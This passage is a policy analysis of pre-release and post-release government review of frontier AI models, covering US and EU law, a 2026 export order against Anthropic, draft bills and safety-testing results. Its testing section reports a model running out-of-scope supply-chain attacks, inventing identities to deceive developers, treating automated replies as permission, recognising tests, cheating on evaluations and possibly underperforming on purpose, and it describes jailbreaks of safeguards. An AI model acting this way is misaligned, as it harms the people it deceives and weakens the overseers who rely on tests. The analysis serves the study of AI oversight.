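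The equations also leave out legitimacy. The planner in them maximises total welfare without needing a statute, holding hearings or facing an election. Because only the total counts, a loss spread thinly across a billion people is treated the same as an equal loss suffered by one town, although the public would be unlikely to react to both in the same way.

Even if review is judged only by its effects, whether it is worthwhile can depend almost entirely on a guess about how likely the model is to be harmful. In the worked example, that probability was 0.1, and review became worthwhile at a switching cost of 32.5. If the probability is 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the switching cost has to exceed about 2,360.

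## Legal and procedural arguments about legitimacy

Officials have to answer to courts, and the objections they meet depend partly on when they act. A developer resisting a compulsory review before release would mainly argue that the review violates its freedom of speech and that no law requires it. After release, a developer or customer resisting an order would mainly invoke fair procedure and reliance interests.

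### Approval before release as a restraint on speech

American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, in which the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing an AI model is a form of speech, requiring developers to get approval first resembles requiring a licence to publish.

The best-known case about software began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he needed an export licence because it classed encryption as a munition. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal district court held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. By 1999, the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing under its Export Administration Regulations, the same rules it used against Anthropic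 in June 2026. That year, two of the three judges who heard the case at the Ninth Circuit appeals court found that those rules gave officials boundless discretion and too few procedural safeguards. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* binds no other court.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that *Bernstein* would help a developer much. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers discuss them with one another, but nobody reads a model's weights. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that only a machine executes, and say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. But the 1999 panel left that question open, because Snuffle did not involve object code. The comparison is sensible, but it has less legal support than they suggest.

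Some think a model's outputs have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights, because the outputs are speech that a person produces with a tool. The Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive speech, even from foreign propagandists. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether weights or outputs are protected.

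Even if a court treated a model as speech, an approval requirement could survive. A licensing scheme for speech normally needs clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts are more lenient towards rules that apply regardless of what the speech is about. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is hard to describe as such a rule, since the tester has to read the answer. If the rule did depend on content, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

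Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept biological weapons as a comparable danger more readily than the loss of human control over AI. The Court also deferred to the government's security concerns when it upheld the TikTok law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

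A developer could also raise the speech objection after release. An order withdrawing a hosted model forbids every answer it would have given from then on, so the developer could call the order a prior restraint. This case might be stronger than the one against licensing before release, because a licensing statute can include the four safeguards and an emergency letter usually lacks them.

### Authority for a review, and its cost to small firms

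The lack of a statute is the more serious obstacle to compulsory review. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot create a licensing regime unless Congress has already granted the power. She mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, as one law the government might try. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. They also think slow rulemaking is a larger obstacle to approval regulation than the First Amendment.

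The present framework avoids the problem by being voluntary, but courts do not always accept a government's claim that a scheme is voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban anything sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was an unlawful prior restraint. De Mooy suspects that the AI laboratories cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. A developer would struggle to prove that in court, and one that hopes for government contracts has good reason not to sue.

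Review can also favour large firms. Secure facilities, specialist staff and a month's delay cost roughly the same whether a developer has a million customers or a thousand. If the framework is unpublished, large firms also have the advantage of knowing rules that smaller developers may not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview.

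One reply is that the framework reportedly covers only the most capable models, so it burdens only the leading developers. This addresses the complaint about cost fairly well, but not the one about favouritism among customers. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that have early access to models and were chosen without published criteria. A bank with early access can use a model to find and fix flaws in its software before a competitor can use the same model.

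### Due process and reliance after release

Once a model is on the market, the constitutional argument turns to due process, the rule that government may not take someone's liberty or property without fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
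- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because he could submit written evidence before his benefits stopped and have a full hearing later. A company's interest in its AI model is plainly large. The risk of a mistake is high if officials act on one tester's unconfirmed report, and a day's discussion with the developer's engineers might reduce it considerably. But if attackers are already using the model, a day may be too long. Courts usually allow the government to act first in a real emergency if a hearing follows promptly.

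Due process protects only people who have an entitlement to lose. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to specify what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A developer waiting for a first approval has a weaker claim than one that already holds a licence.

Customers have a weak claim to a hearing when the government orders a developer to withdraw an AI model. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's right to public funding, and the residents, who would have to move, demanded a hearing. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. A clinic that loses its AI model because the government acted against the developer is in much the same position.

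Administrative law gives reliance more weight. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. It must explain more fully if people have relied seriously on the old policy. In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Court set aside the government's decision to end a programme protecting about 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because officials had not considered how those people had arranged their lives around it. The government argued that the programme had never promised them anything, but the Court held that officials still had to consider their reliance, even if the lack of a promise might make it count for less.

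Under these cases, an agency withdrawing a widely used model would have to consider a transition period or an exemption for hospitals. It could reject both if it explained why. This duty is weaker if the government never had a policy on the model, because users would then be relying on its silence. But users could rely on a published decision clearing the model for release, so passing a model in an early review can make it harder to justify withdrawing the model later.

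The presumption against retroactive laws gives developers only limited protection. The Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations. A ban on offering a model in the future is therefore not retroactive, even if users have already spent heavily on it. Fining a developer for a release that was lawful at the time would be retroactive, and courts presume that Congress did not intend this unless it clearly said so.

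### Proportionality and expectations in European law

European courts examine the substance of an intervention more closely. Under the principle of *proportionality*, a measure must be suitable for its aim, be no more restrictive than necessary, and not impose burdens that outweigh the aim. If a filter or a limit on certain customers would deal with the risk, the European Commission should try that before seeking a model's withdrawal. It must also hear the provider first, normally allowing at least ten working days for a response, unless the matter is too urgent.

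The principle of *legitimate expectations* protects people who acted on a precise and unconditional assurance from the authorities. In *Mulder* (1988), dairy farmers who had accepted public money to stop producing milk for a time won their case after new quotas shut them out of the market. An AI provider would rarely have such a strong case, since the AI Act gives notice that the Commission may seek a model's withdrawal.

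Late action can satisfy both principles. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on a previously authorised antibiotic in animal feed, although the science was incomplete. The court required a scientific assessment of the risk and would not have accepted a purely hypothetical risk as grounds for the ban. European law therefore makes it easier to withdraw a product from the market when officials have already collected evidence on it.

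### Why export law escapes much of this review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how American agencies make decisions. The exemption covers both public notice and comment and the provisions for judicial review, including the standard that the Supreme Court applied in *Fox* and *Regents*. A customer therefore cannot ask a court to overturn an export order simply because officials ignored everyone who relied on the product.

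A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials exceeded the statute, but the Supreme Court in 2025 likened claims that an agency exceeded its powers to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. One reason for these exemptions is that if officials had to invite public comment on a proposed ban on selling a component to a foreign army, the army could stock up before the ban took effect. The justification is weaker when an order cuts off a service to lawyers and shopkeepers with no connection to any army.

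Judges also defer to the executive on security, but not always, as Anthropic's lawsuits over a different measure show. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge saw no credible threat behind it, and Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found the motive to be the company's public criticism of the administration during contract talks. But in September, in a separate suit, a divided appeals panel in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models on security grounds (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against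 DOD*).

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's letter of June 12, 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

The export regulations cover technology sent abroad and *deemed exports*, the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that use of a hosted model fits neither description well, because the user gets answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it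 does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce would probably reply that access to a model might eventually give away the technology through *distillation*, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation with a model a release.

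The letter's scope was also a problem. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to every foreigner. It also did not explain which military-intelligence use the models enabled. Sanctions law reaches some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers.

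Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's authority. He called it plausible, though he thought the facts were murky. He distinguished controls on weights, outputs and access. Export law fits weights best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including those needed to fix the flaw. Some outputs might also count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled cyber tool, but this would justify blocking only dangerous answers, not every answer.

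Access as a whole is the hardest to fit under export-control law. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members doubted that existing law covered it. Rozenshtein thought Commerce could defend a blanket ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters did not work. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a tester had got past the filters and obtained help with a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

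Rozenshtein published his article a day before Bloomberg printed the letter, so he had to rely on Anthropic's description. The letter's text favours the Harvard essay's reading, because it imposes the licence requirement on the two models by name and not on any class of dangerous output. Commerce could have written a narrower order with a better legal basis.

### The suit by Legion LegalTech

No court has decided the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for trial lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, sued the government in Washington. It said it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers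 and that the exemption for informational materials applied.

On July 7, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. A plaintiff who drops a case this early can usually refile it, but with the order rescinded, a judge had little left to stop. Courts sometimes decide such cases anyway, if the dispute is likely to recur between the same parties and always ends too quickly for a ruling. Otherwise, a government can avoid a judgment by lifting each order before the court rules.

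The suit is also weak evidence of what customers suffered. Legion used the word "existential" in its own complaint, and no judge tested the claim. Anthropic, which had more to lose than any customer, said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

### Early review without users or publicity

Supporters of early review often argue that it is more legitimate because nobody yet relies on the product. Officials do have fewer interests to weigh at that stage, but they still need a statute that authorizes the review and a clear standard for the developer to meet. Some reliance also exists before release, since the developer has spent heavily on training and its early partners may have planned around the release date.

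When a model has no users yet, fewer people will complain about a government decision to restrict it. Legion sued eleven days after the June order, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter disputing that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous. If officials quietly persuade a company to hold back a model for a month, no customer loses access to anything, and the company may prefer to say nothing. An unpublished, voluntary review can be as arbitrary as an order issued after release, and outsiders are less likely to find out about it.

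De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes to judge the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

- *What makes a model covered?* A developer should be able to predict the answer before training ends.
- *How long can the review last?* There should be a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.
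- *Who gets early access?* The government should publish the criteria.
- *How can a developer contest a decision?* It should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority.
- *What will the public learn?* At a minimum, the government should publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and give prompt notice of any restriction.

Judged by what is public, the framework fails most of these tests. The order partly answers only the question of length, by setting a 30-day maximum. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent for doing better, because the government has for decades published thresholds there, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

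A commentary in Semafor defends the secrecy, with reservations. It agrees that nobody would trust a secret test for cars or medicines, but argues that the government has no mature AI safety test to hide. On this view, the review's real use is to give officials a head start on new capabilities for cyberattack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide the test questions and results, but it doesn't explain why a developer shouldn't know how long the review lasts or how to appeal. If so, passing the review is also weak evidence that a model is safe, yet De Mooy expects companies to advertise that they have completed it.

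The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the classified process but bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The agencies would still make the final decision. The NSA's director both helps to set the standard and applies it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch an error. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. The research centres are independent of industry because they take no money from the developers. But they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so a company in a dispute with the Pentagon might not regard them as neutral.

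### Proposals for a lawful emergency power

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, adequate funding and protections against control by the industry it regulates. Allied governments could eventually recognise one another's reviews. To those who say that industry or politicians would control such an agency, he replies that the existing process is worse. In June, the government acted on a report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the report. Rasser is right about that weakness, but a new agency would not necessarily resist pressure any better. That would depend on who can appoint and dismiss its head, and who pays for the testing.

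Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) proposes using existing agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the severity that justifies an order, the notice period and the route of appeal. CAISI is currently too small for this role. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the June 2026 draft of the act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present allocation.

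That draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, later split it into several bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, deals with catastrophic risk and would create its own emergency power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the version they introduced in July.

| | Atlantic Council | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | Broad, ongoing harm, in writing | Present or impending catastrophic risk; a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination |
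| Expiry | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Challenge | Appeal against published criteria | Chance to fix the problem first, unless too urgent; expedited hearing with the burden on the Commerce Secretary; then federal court |
| Congress | Commerce and intelligence committees receive the finding within 48 hours | Receives every order, and a report twice a year |

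The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so none of these expiry dates would have ended it. The written finding and the hearing would have mattered more, because they would have put the disputed facts before a third party. The required findings also differ in whether they allow action before harm occurs. A jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited causes no "ongoing" harm, so the Atlantic Council's standard would forbid preventive action when an order might do the most good. The FRONTIER Act allows preventive action, and its orders can cover models in development or internal use as well as after release.

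The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The June order would have fallen far short of this threshold on Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, but might have met it on Sacks's. It is unclear how the bill would treat Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same, because one clause covers only assistance with a weapon that is "not publicly available", while another excludes information only if people can find it somewhere other than in an AI model.

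Under the July version, federal officials may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency power. Commerce might still be able to use export controls by saying that it was acting against foreign military intelligence instead. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but it does not require approval before release. The duty to hire verifiers, the bill's heaviest, applies only to firms with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which partly addresses the worry about small competitors. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks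 Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

The FRONTIER Act was referred in July to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to her November 19 summary, the new version would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of that month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Lau and colleagues reported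 on December 1 that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

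## What testing before release has found and missed

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to make a finding about a model before restricting it, and most of the evidence for that finding would come from tests. Government testers have examined frontier models since 2024, but the record of what their tests catch is incomplete because they report mainly to the developers and publish only part of what they find.

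### How a test runs

Testers first ask the developer for several versions of the same model. The version that customers will get has two layers of safeguards. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called *classifiers* read the requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A second version runs without the classifiers, and a third has neither layer. Testing these two versions shows what the model can do and what a thief would have after copying the weights.

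The testers then set the model tasks to measure its capability. For cyber skills, UK AISI uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. For biology, testers ask hard laboratory questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it gave a virology test to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. The model correctly answered about 61 per cent of the questions it did not refuse, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent.

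Testers also attack the safeguards. One measure of the safeguards' strength is how long experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, which works on almost any dangerous request. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement by the British science ministry in December 2025, says this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Even so, UK AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

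Finally, the testers report to the developer, which may repair the fault and send back a new version for them to try.

### Flaws that developers repaired

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that figure does not show how many found a flaw. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is "voluntary product improvements" but does not list any such improvements.

The best-documented CAISI case is from July 2025 and involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. An attacker who combined them with another weakness could take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI had studied the system before launch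 but found the flaws in the released product, so the case is stronger evidence for government testing in general than for testing before release.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response but did not say how long each repair took. Anthropic described a similar collaboration that September. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

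SecureBio, a private organisation, has published a more precise dated account of a repair than either institute has. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. One of its tests checks whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with their classifiers off, but the new one refused only 2.1 per cent. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the updated model refused every request with its classifiers off. The repair seems to have taken about a week, and OpenAI released the model to the public on November 17.

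Ordinary customers would probably have been safe anyway, because the versions with full safeguards blocked every request during the assessment. But SecureBio points out that if an attacker gets past the classifiers, or the developer switches them off for a trusted customer, only the model's own refusals remain.

These cases suggest that early testing can find real faults in time for the developer to fix them before launch. They don't show how often this happens, because developers choose which fixes to announce. Developers might also have found some of the faults themselves.

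### Three British results from 2026

UK AISI publishes more than CAISI, and its results show how quickly a test can become too easy. In spring 2026, it tested GPT-5.5 on *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a weakly defended company. Digital Watch reports that the model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and passed 71.4 per cent of the short expert-level tasks. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the simulation before.

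UK AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence body, helped review the design, and nobody planted a route into the range. The model had to take administrative control of the research section of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in the 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI had planned to use the range for several months, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models broke through the first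 time his staff tested them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target in several ways. No human defenders were watching, one of Windows' protective features was off, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their cyber safeguards on. However, the NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The models succeeded in all 12 attempts, but that is a small sample. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12.

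The third result concerns attacks that nobody asked the model to make. UK AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security test inside a simulation, with its cyber classifiers off, to see whether it would stay within the task. The testers looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed one, against software outside the test's scope, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

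GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because vague instructions could have explained this behaviour, UK AISI rewrote them to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

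The 29.2 per cent rate comes from one scenario, chosen because something might go wrong in it, and the rate in ordinary use is likely to be far lower. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a different simulation with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags, or about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra looked worse than Sol, its predecessor, in the British test and better in this one. OpenAI also concluded from its own evaluations that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Both findings may be correct, since a model can behave better on average and worse in a particular kind of situation, but someone who saw only one of them would have formed the wrong impression.

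### Whether a result has changed a release

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has announced that one of its findings stopped or delayed a release. Developers have changed products' safeguards in response to the agencies' findings, but each change was the developer's decision. A delay could also have happened without being made public.

When results are published limits what anyone else can do with them. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its account of the model's risks and tests, on September 3, and UK AISI published the simulated attacks on September 28. The Zero Energy results came out on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public one has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests.

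Even when testing does not change a release, it can reduce harm by giving potential victims warning. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised British organisations to take unneeded systems off the internet and to repair flaws within hours instead of days. He said none of this advice was new, only more urgent. The advice would have been more useful before the model went on sale, although attackers might also have learned from an early warning what to expect.

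### From a test score to a release decision

A release decision depends on the expected harm from actual use, and a test measures only some of the factors that determine it. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a hosted model for help with a serious break-in, and its safeguards block 98 per cent of them. The remaining 20 get help that raises their chance of success from 5 to 25 per cent, which adds four successful attacks a month. If each attack causes $2 million of damage, the model adds $8 million a month in expected harm.

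A capability test gives some idea of the 25 per cent, and a safeguard test gives some idea of the 98 per cent. Neither shows how many people will try, how well they would have done without the model, or how much damage a successful attack does. If 10,000 people tried instead of 1,000, the same test results would imply a loss of $80 million a month. The 98 per cent could also drop sharply overnight, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of expert work now needed to break a safeguard may not remain an obstacle.

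UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, though Help Net Security notes that it expects a person steering the model to get better results than the model alone. The scores also leave out the benefits of release, such as attacks that defenders prevent by using the same model to find their own flaws first. A high score on Zero Energy is therefore a good reason for stronger safeguards and a staged release, but it is not enough to decide whether the model should be on sale. The June 2026 dispute about how much the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 mattered involved a similar gap in the evidence.

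### Faults that appear only in wide use

Some faults are too rare for a test of reasonable size to find reliably. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Yet if each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 120,000 times a week. Drug regulators face the same problem with rare side effects.

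Other faults are common, but nobody has thought to test for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. The model endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI later admitted that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive acts. Complaints spread over the weekend, and on April 28 the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

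By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although this case is usually cited to show that only real use reveals such faults. The company's standard tests looked fine, and so did a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new version. None of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model despite the testers' comments. A review might have caught the fault if the reviewers had given those comments more weight.

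The rollback also shows how well late action can work under favorable conditions. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on the update in three days. Rolling it back could not help people who had already acted on the model's encouragement, but it ended the problem for everyone else with almost no downside.

Predicting misuse is even harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating it as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on the instructions, tools and other software that people combine with them. Testers who have the model for a few weeks cannot try every combination that millions of users will.

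### Models that recognise a test

A test is most informative when the model behaves as it would in real use, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI observed more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. UK AISI found that an agent in one of its sealed test environments could name the institute and work out who one of its human operators was, despite the staff's precautions.

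A model that recognises a test might look safer than it is if it behaves well because it expects to be graded, or more dangerous if it breaks rules because it has worked out that the targets are imaginary. UK AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its supply-chain results. But it also thinks, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, that GPT-6 Astra could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

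Capability scores can also be misleading. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, reaching the goal by routes the testers had not intended. Cheating can make a model look better at the tested skill than it is. A model could also do badly on purpose to look harmless, and in December 2025 the institute published a comparison of ten ways to detect this.

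Testers can respond by making simulations more realistic, reading transcripts and building scenarios from past incidents. UK AISI did some of all three with Astra, but it admits that nobody yet has a reliable way to spot failures that earlier models never showed. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model that did not attempt a prohibited attack in one test may still do so in another setting.

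### Capability added after the test

A model can become more capable after release even if nobody changes its weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that users can apply more computation to each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. They can also build *scaffolding*, software that gives the model tools, a memory and the ability to continue a task by itself. Ansari estimates that a capability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. The second model would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for presumed systemic risk.

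UK AISI limits how many tokens (short pieces of words) a model may read and write during a test. Claude Mythos Preview's performance on the cyber ranges was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected further gains with a larger budget. Such a test therefore shows what a model can do within its token limit, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may be willing to pay for more tokens.

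Users of open-weight models can also change the weights. UK AISI tested whether developers could make biological models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This did make the models safer, but the effect might not last after someone retrained them.

Short reviews make these problems worse. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI supplied new versions on the twelfth day. Twelve runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy would take three weeks in sequence, though testers with enough computers can run them in parallel. The American framework allows at most 30 days.

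A longer review would help with some of these problems, but no fixed period would solve them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model, its software or its users. They recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. For a government, that would mean clearing a model for a particular set of tools and safeguards, and reviewing it again when the developer adds a major new tool or safeguard. If a later review led to an order, that would be a post-release intervention, so a government that takes testing seriously will probably end up both reviewing models before release and intervening afterward.

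### Harm before release

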